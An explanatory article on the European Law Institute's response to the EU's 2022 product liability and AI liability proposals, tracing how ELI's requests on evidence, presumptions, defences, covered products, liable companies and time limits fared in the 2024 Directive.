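# The European Law Institute's response to the EU's 2022 proposals on AI and product liability

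## The two proposals and ELI's reply

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), published two proposals, one for a new law on compensation for harm from defective products and the other on harm involving artificial intelligence (AI). The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit organisation based in Vienna that drafts and comments on European law, responded to the product proposal in December 2022. Its response is *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), called "the Feedback" here after its subtitle. The EU adopted the product law in 2024, and it starts to apply on 9 December 2026. The Commission withdrew the AI proposal in 2025.

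### Strict liability and fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careful. If a flaw makes a kettle short-circuit and burn its owner, the manufacturer owes compensation even if it ran every check anyone could have asked for. Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, a standard of conduct that the law sets to prevent harm. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a parcel drone operator who disregards the instructions for use. A pedestrian hit by the drone would have to prove the breach and show that it caused the accident.

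The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, when it adopted the Product Liability Directive. (A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law.) The directive made producers liable without fault for death, personal injury and, above a threshold of €500, damage to privately used property. Importers who brought products into the Community were liable as producers. Injured people still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. They had three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. The claim expired in any case ten years after the producer put the product into circulation.

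That design suited goods that were finished when they left the factory. The 1985 text does not mention software, and lawyers disputed whether a program was a "product" at all. The text also tied liability to the moment the producer released the product, which is awkward for a device whose maker keeps changing it through updates.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two reforms, one on strict liability and one on fault-based liability. The first, COM(2022) 495 (the Commission draft), was to replace the 1985 directive and keep liability strict. Its definition of a product included software, and therefore AI systems. Only natural persons could claim compensation, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data.

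The second proposal was the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), COM(2022) 496, or AILD. It covered fault-based claims under national law for what the Commission called "any type of damage and any type of victim". Companies could therefore rely on it, as could people whose only complaint was discrimination, if national law recognised the claim. The defendant could be a business that used an AI system or the one that made it. Member states could keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants than the AILD, whereas the Commission's draft Product Liability Directive barred both more and less favourable rules unless its text allowed them.

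The AILD would have made fault-based claims easier to prove without defining fault or creating new duties of care. The Commission argued that the complexity, autonomy and opacity of AI can make it prohibitively expensive for victims to identify the liable person and prove their case. It had also considered strict liability. In a public consultation that ran from October 2021 to January 2022 and drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to ease the victim's task of proof first and then review, five years after the deadline for national implementing laws, whether operators of certain AI systems should be strictly liable. It declined to reverse the burden of proof because it thought the extra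 liability risk might hamper innovation.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The AILD had two main provisions, Articles 3 and 4. Recruitment software, another of the Commission's examples, illustrates how they work together. Suppose an applicant suspects that the software rejected them because its developer trained it on poor data.

Article 3 dealt with access to evidence. It covered only "high-risk" AI systems, for which the AI Act sets detailed safety requirements. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, was still a proposal at the time.

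1. The applicant asks the provider (the developer) or the user (here the employer) for relevant evidence about the system.
2. If they refuse, the applicant can ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing anyone. The applicant must present enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible.
3. The court may order disclosure of what is necessary and proportionate. It has to weigh the interests of everyone concerned, trade secrets included, and it can also order the holder to preserve the evidence.
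4. If the applicant has already sued one party and the evidence lies with another, the applicant must first make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.
5. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeys the order, the court must presume that the defendant breached the duty of care which the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant can rebut the presumption, that is, disprove it.

The presumption in the last step therefore applied only if a defendant disobeyed a court order. A company that refused the applicant's first request risked only an order, and the presumption did not apply to third parties who withheld evidence.

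Article 4 dealt with causation. In a fault-based claim about AI, the defendant's fault must have influenced what the system did, and what the system did must have caused the damage. The first of these causal links depends on the system's internal workings, which an outsider can see very little of. Article 4 would have required courts to presume that link if three conditions held.

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
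- In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The claimant had proved that this output or failure gave rise to the damage.

The applicant would have to prove the breach of the rules on training data and show that the rejection caused a loss. If the poor data were reasonably likely to have influenced the rejection, the court would presume that they had. The Commission stated in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that a failure to file a document or register with an authority would not suffice, because it is not reasonably likely to affect a system's output.

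Further conditions depended on the defendant and the system:

| Type of claim | When the presumption was available |
|---|---|
| Against the provider of a high-risk system | Only for breach of AI Act duties on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action |
| Against the user of a high-risk system | Where the user ignored the instructions, failed to monitor or suspend the system as required, or fed it data irrelevant to its purpose |
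| About a system that is not high-risk | Only if the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link |
| Against a private, non-professional user | Only if that person materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or failed to set them when required and able to do so |

In high-risk cases the defendant could also block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. The Commission expected that the records the AI Act requires companies to keep might sometimes be enough. This is in some tension with Article 3, because a claimant who won generous disclosure might lose the presumption as a result, at least if they also had access to someone who could interpret the material. Where the presumption did apply, the defendant could still rebut it, for instance by proving that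 something else had caused the damage.

These measures offered only modest help. Claimants still had to prove fault unless the defendant defied a court order, and they always had to prove that the AI's output caused the damage. The Commission described rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" available. Its staff produced an updated text, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to match the final AI Act, but the proposal never became law.

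### ELI and its four papers

ELI conducts research, makes recommendations and offers practical guidance on European legal development. The University of Vienna has hosted its secretariat since 2011. Six law professors wrote the Feedback. Christiane Wendehorst of Austria, ELI's scientific director, chaired the project. Bernhard A. Koch of Austria and Jean-Sébastien Borghetti of France led the drafting as reporters. The other three members were Piotr Machnikowski of Poland, Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell of Spain and Pascal Pichonnaz of Switzerland, who was also ELI's president. Koch had earlier co-written a comparative study of national liability law that the Commission drew on for the AILD.

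The group had earlier ELI work to build on in September 2022. ELI had published its first paper on the subject, Christian Twigg-Flesner's *Guiding Principles for Updating the EU Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, in January 2021. When the Commission opened its consultation that autumn, a small ELI working group under Koch prepared a response, which ELI submitted in early 2022. According to ELI's project page, *Reform of the Product Liability Directive*, two Commission officials gave very positive feedback on it. The working group had thought of specific amendments to the 1985 directive but had run out of time to develop them.

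So ELI drafted its own directive. Between March and June 2022 the team, which then included Twigg-Flesner, turned a tentative text by Wendehorst into a complete legislative proposal with comments. The team's advisory committee had members from the European consumer organisation BEUC, the insurers' association Insurance Europe and two lawyers' bodies. ELI's Council approved the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (the ELI Draft) on 5 July 2022, twelve weeks before the Commission published its own text. ELI meant the draft to influence the Commission's reform and to serve as a reference point in later debate.

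After the Commission's proposals appeared, the same team reconvened without Twigg-Flesner. The Council approved the Feedback on 1 December 2022, ELI submitted it on 9 December, and the final version followed on 26 January 2023. Much of it compares two draft laws. The team set out the Commission's articles, commented on those it wanted to change or clarify, and in many places recommended the wording of the ELI Draft, which it reprinted in an annex.

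ELI viewed the draft favourably overall. It was "happy to see" that the Commission had acted on calls for reform, including its own. It strongly supported the extension to digital products, including AI, and the recognition that manufacturers keep updating products after sale. It called the draft a "predominantly balanced solution" and "a solid foundation" for replacing the 1985 law. But it also requested many changes, including substantive ones to the rules on proof, the manufacturer's defences, the range of products, harms and companies covered, and the time limits.

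The Feedback gives only the product liability draft this article-by-article treatment. It was ELI's contribution to the Commission's consultation on that draft. ELI's announcement, *ELI Provides Feedback on the European Commission's Proposal* (2022), mentions both proposals but presents comments only on the product liability draft. The Feedback discusses the AILD mainly in a two-page closing part. There ELI asks whether AI needs separate rules at all and suggests putting a liability rule for all technologies in the product liability directive. It proposes no amendments to Articles 3 and 4 of the AILD.

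### From the Commission draft to the law of 2024

The EU adopted an amended version of the Commission draft on 23 October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) (the 2024 Directive) and published it on 18 November. As of 6 December 2026, the directive is in force, but its liability rules do not yet apply to any product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it into national law.

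The new rules cover products that a business places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. A correction of 7 May 2026 set that date. The 2024 text had read "after 9 December", which would have left goods first marketed on 9 December under neither law, because the 1985 directive continues to govern only products from before that day. The 1985 directive will remain important for years, since a kettle that its manufacturer first supplied on 8 December 2026 stays under it even if the kettle injures someone in 2035.

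Not every member state will be ready by the deadline. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled a vote for 8 October 2026 on a bill to replace the 1989 act that implemented the old directive, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, on the parliament's website. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the bill passed that day and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and Januschewsky found no government bill on the Austrian parliament's website on 4 December. If Austria misses the deadline, people injured there generally cannot invoke the directive itself against a private company, although Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

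## Evidence, presumptions and the manufacturer's defence

Even under strict liability, injured people have to prove a defect and its link to their injury, and the manufacturer usually holds most of the evidence about the defect.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital patient receives morphine through an infusion pump, which feeds the drug into her bloodstream at a controlled rate. The pump reached the EU market in 2027, and its software uses machine learning to adjust the rate to her breathing. One night she receives several times the intended dose, stops breathing and suffers brain damage. The software may have failed, a nurse may have typed in the wrong dose, or a sensor may have slipped. The manufacturer is based outside the EU, an EU company imported the pump, and another firm wrote the software. The patient does not know which of these companies to sue, or whether to sue the hospital instead.

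### Getting hold of the evidence

Article 8 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have let the patient ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. She would first have had to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The draft did not define plausibility, but the test must require less than full proof, since claimants need disclosure to get that proof. A hospital record of the prescribed dose and a blood test showing far more morphine than that dose could explain would probably be enough.

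The court could order only the disclosure that was necessary and proportionate to support the claim. It might order the pump's dosing records for that night and the test reports on the software, but not everything the manufacturer holds on its other products. According to the recitals, a company might have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. If the material contained trade secrets, such as the dosing algorithm, the court could admit only a few people to the hearing or release redacted copies. If the defendant failed to disclose what it had to, the court would presume that the pump was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

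The European Law Institute called this sanction severe but expected it to make the right to evidence effective. It objected that the wording seemed to let people request disclosure only after they had sued, when they often need information earlier to find out who is liable and whether a claim is worth bringing. The patient might sue the importer and then learn from the dosing records that a nurse had entered the wrong dose. ELI therefore suggested extending the disclosure mechanism to preliminary proceedings.

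The 2024 Directive did not take that step. Its Article 9(1) applies to people claiming compensation "in proceedings before a national court", so the EU right clearly begins with the lawsuit. Article 9(7) leaves any national rules on pre-trial disclosure in place, so what the patient can learn before suing depends on the country. The recitals also leave disclosure by third parties to national law (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024, text of 25 September 2024). If she sues only the importer, the Directive gives her no right to evidence from the software firm or the hospital. The AILD would have let people seek evidence before suing, and from companies they were not suing, but only about high-risk AI systems.

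The 2024 Directive added two rules on disclosure. Under Article 9(6), a court can require a party to present evidence in an easily understandable form, which would help the patient if the manufacturer gave her thousands of pages of raw log data. Article 9(2) gives defendants a right to evidence too, if they show that they need it to counter the claim. The importer might ask for the patient's medical records, to see whether an illness or another drug had stopped her breathing. If a defendant withholds evidence, the product is presumed defective, but the directive creates no presumption against a claimant who does the same and leaves the consequences to national law.

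### Three ways to ease the burden of proof

Disclosure may not resolve the dispute. The records might show, for example, that the software raised the dose at two in the morning, but not why. Article 9 of the Commission draft contained several presumptions in the patient's favour, which ELI sorted into three legislative techniques. Article 10 of the 2024 Directive keeps all three.

| Technique | What the patient has to show | What the court presumes |
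|---|---|---|
| Sanction for withholding evidence | The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The pump was defective |
| Presumption from proven facts | The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the harm | The pump was defective |
| Presumption from proven facts | The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
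| Lower standard of proof | Full proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. ELI warned that the mixture might be difficult for national legislators to implement, but it approved of the content, which it thought would close gaps in the protection of injured people.

The European Commission gave a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. The pump is a harder case, because a sudden rise in the dose might be a software error or a correct response to a false sensor reading. The European Parliament and Council made it slightly easier for claimants to rely on an obvious malfunction by replacing "normal use" with "reasonably foreseeable use". A manufacturer might argue that a nurse who silenced an alarm was not using the pump normally, but it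 would struggle to argue that silencing the alarm was unforeseeable.

A manufacturer's defiance of a disclosure order also helps the patient only partly, because it establishes a defect but not causation. She could then try to show that her injury is typical of the defect, but the defect may be unknown if the manufacturer has withheld the evidence. The lower standard of proof is probably the most important of the three techniques for a case like hers.

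### "Excessive difficulties" and "likely"

Article 9(4) of the Commission draft used that technique. Of the paragraphs on proof, it was the one ELI most wanted the Commission to reconsider or at least rephrase. It applied where technical or scientific complexity caused the claimant "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect, causation or both. The claimant also had to show, "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence", that the product had contributed to the damage, and that it was likely to be defective or its defectiveness was a likely cause of the damage.

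ELI asked who must find the proof excessively difficult. A court could consider how hard proof was for the individual claimant or how hard the problem itself was. The individual test might deny the presumption to a software engineer injured by the infusion pump if her insurer paid for experts, even though another patient would get it for the same overdose.

ELI also thought the draft set two different standards of proof. If the claimant had to show only that a defect was likely, a probability of 51% would be enough. But ELI argued that in most jurisdictions "sufficiently relevant evidence" means more than that. Suppose a patient is harmed, and experts put the chance of a software defect at 60% and the chance of a nurse's error at 40%. The patient would meet the 51% standard but fail a stricter one. The two phrases could be reconciled if "likely" meant the required probability and "sufficiently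 relevant" meant the required quality of the evidence, but the draft did not explain them that way.

Article 10(4) of the 2024 Directive omits the phrase "sufficiently relevant evidence" and the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council noted that national law often requires a high degree of probability, and that insisting on it in cases under Article 10(4) would undermine the right to compensation. The claimant therefore has to show only that the product was likely to be defective or that the defect was likely to have caused the damage. This supports ELI's figure of 51%, although the Directive doesn't give a number.

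If a court applies the low threshold separately to the defect and to causation, the manufacturer could lose a case in which it was probably not responsible. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the pump was defective, and a 51% chance that the defect, if there was one, caused the overdose. The chance that both are true is only about 26%, but the manufacturer could still lose unless it rebutted one of the presumptions. A court could avoid this by asking whether the defect and the causal link are likely in combination, but the directive does not require it to.

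The final text kept the phrase "excessive difficulties". Under the recitals, courts should assess complexity case by case, using factors that closely fit the pump, including an innovative medical device, machine learning, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove it. She also does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. The presumption is still not automatic for AI. ELI's question also remains open, because the Commission draft already contained these passages in nearly the same words when ELI asked it. The listed factors mostly concern the technology, which suggests an objective test, but Article 10(4) also requires courts to consider "all the relevant circumstances of the case",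 which might include the claimant's own resources.

### ELI's logging rule

The ELI Draft instead left the general standard of proof to the member states, provided they did not make proof too onerous, and told them to consider factors such as the parties' unequal access to information. Its Article 9(3) moved the burden of proving a defect or causation to the defendant in two situations.

- The law required the product to record information about its operation, so that people could establish whether a risk existed or had materialised, and the product lacked the means to do so. The burden also moved if the company controlling the records failed to give the victim reasonable access to them.
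- The product did not conform to safety law or to European technical standards on the kind of risk that might have caused the harm.

Suppose the law required the infusion pump to log every change of dose. Under the ELI Draft, if the pump kept no log, or the manufacturer refused to let the patient see it, the manufacturer would have to prove that the pump was not defective or had not caused the overdose. The rule does not mention a court order or a pending lawsuit, so a refusal before the patient sued could count against the manufacturer later. The ELI Draft thus partly addressed the problem of early access to evidence for products with compulsory logs.

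In the recitals of the 2024 Directive, the European Parliament and Council stated, as the Commission had, that a product without legally required logging breaches a safety requirement, so the court presumes a defect. The patient must still prove causation unless another presumption helps her. If the pump has a log and the manufacturer withholds it, she has to use the disclosure procedure to get it. Breaching a European standard triggers the presumption of defect only if the law makes that standard mandatory. ELI did not press for its logging rule in its comments on Article 9.

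### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the patient proves a defect and causation, the manufacturer can avoid liability through the development risk defence. It must prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For example, the pump's software might have a fault that occurs only in response to a rare breathing pattern and that no known test would have revealed.

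ELI questioned the need for this defence but accepted that many member states might not agree to abolish it. Most respondents to the Commission's consultation also opposed removing it. ELI therefore focused on the wording of draft Article 10(1)(e) and made four criticisms. The final law addresses two of them.

The draft reserved the defence for manufacturers. Importers could use it under the 1985 directive, which made them liable as producers. In the pump case, the importer would have had to compensate the patient for a defect that the manufacturer could not have discovered, and might not have recovered the money from the manufacturer. ELI argued that importers should have the same defences as the companies from which they seek reimbursement. Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 Directive opens the defence to every economic operator.

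The draft would also have ended the member states' right to exclude the defence. The European Commission wanted the same conditions for manufacturers and the same protection for consumers throughout the EU. ELI found the change inexplicable, because it would have forced Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain to introduce the defence or extend it to all products, against their earlier choices. Article 18 of the 2024 Directive lets countries keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also adopt new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and in the public interest. A country planning a new exclusion must wait six months after notifying the Commission, unless the Commission gives its non-binding opinion sooner. The patient's claim could therefore succeed in one member state and fail in another on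 identical facts.

ELI's criticism of the timing clause had less effect. The Commission's draft referred to knowledge when the product reached the market, when it went into service "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. ELI objected that a court seemed free to choose among these times, which the Commission cannot have intended. The 2024 Directive still has the "or". Suppose that in 2029, while the manufacturer is still supplying updates, researchers publish a method for finding the pump's software error, and the overdose happens in 2030. The defence succeeds if the court looks at 2027, when the pump reached the market, and fails if it looks at the whole period of control. One recital mentions only the period of control, which favours the patient, but another repeats the alternatives. The ELI Draft had the same problem, since it referred to the time when the company supplied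 the product "or the last authorised update".

ELI's remaining point was about the word "objective", which the Commission had placed before "state of scientific and technical knowledge". In a 1997 case before the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Tesauro had contrasted American research in an international journal with a study by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that did not circulate outside the region. ELI replied that anyone can now find such a paper online and translate it automatically. Manufacturers therefore have far more knowledge to keep track of than in 1985, and ELI wanted the law to specify what they must show. The final text keeps "objective" but does not specify this. A recital refers to the most advanced knowledge "accessible", whatever the company actually knew, as the Commission's draft already did.

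Machine learning may narrow the defence further. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The pump's manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it could not have known its software might learn something dangerous, though it might still argue that nobody could have discovered the particular error.

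### Industry's objection

Companies thought that the new rules on evidence helped claimants too much. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE warned of a "litigation culture" in *Product Liability Directive* (2023), published with a joint industry letter as the final negotiations began. It argued that the vague concept of "excessive difficulties" would in effect reverse the burden of proof. It also said that disclosure would be costly even before trial, and that smaller companies in particular would settle weak claims to avoid the expense. It thought lawyers and commercial litigation funders would benefit most.

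DIGITALEUROPE made some requests that match the final text. It wanted defendants to have a right to evidence from claimants, which Article 9(2) of the 2024 Directive provides. It also criticised a European Parliament amendment under which a "possibility" of a defect could have triggered the presumption, and the Directive requires likelihood instead.

The European Commission had answered the charge of reversal in its proposal, where it said it had considered making manufacturers prove that their products were not defective. It had decided against this, as it had with the AILD, here warning of higher prices as well. In its consultation, 77% of respondents thought that injured people had difficulty meeting the burden of proof when products were technically complex, though only 38% of business and industry organisations agreed. The Commission estimated that easing the burden of proof, together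 with loosening limits on claims, would raise compensation by between €0.2 million and €43.5 million a year and producers' insurance premiums by between €14.4 million and €28.7 million. These sums are small for the whole EU, but the upper estimate for compensation is more than 200 times the lower one. The estimates also provide little information about legal costs and forced settlements, which were a large part of the industry's complaint.

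The effect on innovation is just as uncertain. Harta and Mazzone (2023) called it controversial in *Product Liability*, a policy brief for the German think tank cep. Liability makes new products more expensive to develop and can drive useful ones, possibly including vaccines, from the market. But Harta and Mazzone also cited evidence that product liability leads companies to spend more on research and development, because it gives them a reason to make their products safer.

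## Which products, harms and companies are covered, and for how long

The rules on proof help only people whose claims the directive covers. Coverage depends on what injured them, what they lost, whom they can sue and how long ago the product reached the market. ELI asked for changes on all four points.

### Software, files and raw materials

The Commission's draft explicitly covered software as a product, and the European Law Institute (ELI) wanted it to explicitly cover software as a service too (software that customers use over the internet, usually by subscription). If a hospital subscribes to a dosing program for its infusion pumps that runs on the supplier's servers, a wrong dose harms the patient just as much as if the hospital had bought and installed the program. ELI saw no reason for the victim's rights to depend on how the supplier sold the software, especially since the draft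 already covered digital services that a product needs to work.

A recital in the Commission draft already mentioned software accessed through the cloud. Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) adds software "supplied through a software-as-a-service model". The definition in Article 4(1) still includes "software" without further detail, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so software supplied this way probably counts as a product.

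ELI also asked about digital content that is not software. It assumed the Commission meant to exclude mere information, but thought some other content might be equivalent to software. Under recitals 13 and 16, the content of media files and e-books is not a product, while a file that controls a 3D printer is. An e-book that describes a poisonous mushroom as edible therefore falls outside the directive. An app that identifies mushrooms from photos is software, but a court might still have to decide whether a wrong answer from the app, or from a chatbot, is a defect in the software or mere information.

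ELI thought raw materials should count as components, and Article 4 of the 2024 Directive lists them as both products and components. The supplier of a contaminated chemical can therefore be liable alongside the company that used it to make skin cream. ELI also wanted the law to settle whether waste and human blood, cells and tissue are products, which lawyers in the member states dispute. The Directive mentions none of these.

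### The tyre example and other harms

Suppose a faulty tyre bursts and the car hits a barrier, breaking the driver's wrist and doing €9,000 worth of damage to the car. The driver can claim for the wrist from the tyre maker in any case, but the claim for the car depends on whether the tyre came with it or was fitted later.

The Commission draft excluded damage to a product caused by one of its own components, and ELI used tyres to show what was wrong with this. Owners could claim for damage to the car if they had bought the faulty tyres themselves, with the car or as replacements, but not if the tyres were part of the car's original equipment. ELI thought this absurd, since the owner has the same loss either way. It wanted owners always to have a claim against the component maker, which would also mean fewer lawsuits between carmakers and their suppliers. It accepted that nobody should claim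 under the directive for the faulty tyre itself, because contract law deals with that better.

The European Union kept the exclusion and wrote ELI's distinction into the law. Article 6(1)(b)(ii) rules out the claim for the car if the carmaker fitted the tyre or someone else did so within the carmaker's control. That would cover a dealer who fitted it with the carmaker's consent, but not a repair shop that fitted a brand the carmaker had merely recommended. The exclusion also applies to software. If a factory-installed driver-assistance program steers a car into its owner's garage, the owner can claim for injuries and for the garage but not for the car, though a contract claim against the seller may still be possible.

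ELI also asked, unsuccessfully, for liability to cover leaked data. The Commission draft covered the loss or corruption of data, and ELI regarded leakage as part of the same problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a claim against organisations that mishandle their personal data. But if a security flaw lets a thief copy photos stored only on the owner's phone, there may be no such organisation to sue. The ELI Draft would have covered that case. Recital 20 of the final law distinguishes data leaks from the destruction or corruption of data, and recital 24 adds that privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability.

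The final law also covers less lost data than the Commission's draft. The draft excluded only data used exclusively for professional purposes, whereas Article 6(1)(c) excludes any data used for professional purposes, even in part. The European Parliament and Council wanted this change to avoid too many lawsuits. Suppose a faulty update ruins a freelance photographer's laptop and wipes its disk. If she also used the laptop privately, she can claim for the laptop and the cost of recovering her family photos, but not for her clients' pictures. If she has a free backup of the family photos, she has no financial loss to claim for them.

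ELI did better on non-material loss, such as pain and suffering. The Commission draft defined damage as "material losses" and dealt with other losses only in a recital. The vast majority of EU countries compensate pain and suffering, and ELI thought the Commission could not have meant to stop them, so it asked for an express rule. Article 6(2) now gives a right to compensation for non-material losses, as far as national law allows it.

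ELI also wanted to stop member states from extending their product liability rules to harms that the directive leaves out, such as damage to business property, which would have limited claims. ELI argued that such extensions undermine a common European regime. The final law does not expressly ban them. Article 6 limits the right to compensation under the directive to the listed harms and does not affect "other liability regimes".

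Only natural persons can claim, despite ELI's objection. In some member states, families own their homes through a company for tax reasons. If a defective washing machine burns such a house down, the family can claim for their own furniture, but the company cannot claim for the building, even though nobody used it for business. ELI wanted to delete the words "natural persons" and rely on the exclusion of professional property to keep business claims out.

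ELI welcomed the end of the €500 threshold for property damage. The EU also abolished the member states' option to cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more. The ELI Draft would have kept that option with an updated minimum.

### Who has to pay

A person harmed by an imported product may be unable to get a response from a manufacturer on another continent, so Article 8 of the 2024 Directive makes other companies liable in a set order.

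1. The manufacturer of the product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative (a firm with a written mandate to act for it in the EU) are liable as well.
3. If there is no importer established in the EU and no authorised representative, the fulfilment service provider is liable. This is a company that performs at least two of four tasks, namely storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods, without owning them.
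4. If the injured person cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
5. The same rule applies to an online platform, but only if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product.

ELI wanted to move such platforms to third place, above fulfilment service providers, and make them liable like importers. It argued that platforms win the buyer's trust, are better placed to identify the manufacturer and can arrange in advance to recover their costs from it. A fulfilment service provider may not know what products it is handling. ELI also wanted to hold these providers liable only if they had a lasting business relationship with the manufacturer.

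Suppose a phone charger from a manufacturer outside the EU sets fire to a flat in Lyon. The buyer ordered it on a platform that appeared to be the seller, and a Polish warehouse packed and posted it. There is no importer or authorised representative. Under the final law, the warehouse is liable, and the platform can escape liability by naming the warehouse within a month. If the platform runs the warehouse itself, it is liable as a fulfilment service provider. Under ELI's proposal, a platform established in the EU would have been liable, and the warehouse would not.

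Other groups disagreed about platform liability. In *New Product Liability Directive*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, De Luca (2023) reported that the consumer organisation BEUC thought the conditions for holding platforms liable might make the rule ineffective. The industry association DOT Europe replied that marketplaces don't have access to the products or control over them.

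ELI's objection to the definition of "importer" succeeded. The Commission draft defined an importer as someone "established within the Union", a limit absent from the 1985 directive, and ELI warned that companies could escape liability by moving out of the EU. ELI also found that the draft contradicted itself, because it made fulfilment service providers liable only if no importer or authorised representative was established in the EU, but by definition both always were. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), a compromise draft that the member states' governments discussed in May 2023, dropped the phrase for importers. The final law did too, but it still requires authorised representatives to be established in the EU.

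ELI wanted the directive's articles to name refurbishers and make them liable, with a defence for defects in parts they had not touched, but the adopted text still mentions refurbishment only in the recitals. The Commission draft treated anyone who substantially modified a product outside the original manufacturer's control as its new manufacturer. ELI pointed out that a refurbisher, unlike someone who tunes a car to change its performance, aims to restore a product to its original condition and often advertises it as good as new. Under the adopted text, a company that replaces a phone's battery with an identical one will usually not count as a manufacturer, because it has not changed the phone's purpose or increased its risks. If the new battery catches fire, the victim can sue the battery's manufacturer.

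ELI also asked whether a repair shop that substantially modified a customer's product would become its manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), the shop becomes the manufacturer only if it then puts the product on the market or into service.

Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. ELI secured a clarification that another person's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce or exclude a company's liability to the victim. It was less successful on recourse, the right of the company that paid to recover money from the others. ELI wanted common rules on evidence and time limits, so that an importer held liable to a consumer on the basis of a presumption would not face a much stricter standard of proof when claiming against the manufacturer. Article 14 confirms the right of recourse but leaves the conditions to national law.

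### Ten years, or 25

The 2024 Directive keeps both time limits of the 1985 directive. ELI supported the three-year period for suing but strongly objected to the ten-year limit. It argued that in most member states, a long time limit gives the defendant a defence but does not destroy the claim. The Commission draft, like the 1985 directive, "extinguished" the right.

The final law drops that word but still ends the claim after ten years, when the injured person is "no longer entitled to compensation". Article 16(2) allows national rules to extend the three-year period by pausing it, which some countries do during settlement talks. Article 17 has no such clause for the ten-year period, so someone who negotiates past the deadline without suing probably loses the claim.

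The ELI Draft would have exempted death and personal injury from the ten-year limit and restarted the limit with each authorised update. Under the final law, it restarts only after a substantial modification. According to recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification, so a product that changes enough after sale may get a new ten-year period.

A time limit that runs from a product's release is hardest on people whose illness develops slowly. Karanikić Mirić pointed out in *Product Liability Reform in the EU* that they might be better off with a much shorter period that began only when the damage occurred. The Commission proposed a 15-year limit for such latent injuries. ELI doubted that this would satisfy the European Court of Human Rights, which had ruled against Switzerland in 2014 over an asbestos victim whose claim had expired before he knew he was ill.

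The Council's draft of May 2023 raised the limit to 20 years, and the final law sets it at 25. If a medicine sold in 2027 causes an illness that appears in 2045, the patient can still sue, which the Commission's draft would not have allowed. But the Swiss victim worked with asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s and learned of his cancer in 2004, so even 25 years might not have been enough for him.

### ELI's requests and the final law

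| ELI's request | Final provision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name software as a service as a product | Article 4(1), recital 13 | Met, in a recital |
| Clarify the position of other digital content | Article 4(1) and (2), recitals 13 and 16 | Partly met |
| Treat raw materials as components | Article 4(4) | Met |
| Let owners claim for a product damaged by its own component (the tyre rule) | Article 6(1)(b)(ii) | Not met |
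| Cover leaked data | Article 6(1)(c), recital 20 | Not met |
| Expressly allow compensation for non-material loss | Article 6(2) | Met |
| Stop member states from adding excluded harms | Article 6(1) and (3) | Not met |
| Let legal persons claim | Articles 1 and 5 | Not met |
| Cover importers wherever established | Article 4(12) | Met |
| Rank platforms above fulfilment service providers | Article 8(1) and (4) | Not met |
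| Limit fulfilment service providers' liability to lasting relationships | Article 4(13) | Not met |
| Name refurbishers | Articles 4(18) and 8(2) | Not met |
| Clarify when a modifier becomes a manufacturer | Article 8(2) | Met |
| Stop third parties' conduct from excluding liability | Article 13(1) | Met |
| Set common minimum rules on recourse | Article 14 | Partly met |
| Replace extinction with an ordinary limitation period | Article 17(1) | Not met |
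| Allow more time for latent injuries | Article 17(2) | Partly met |

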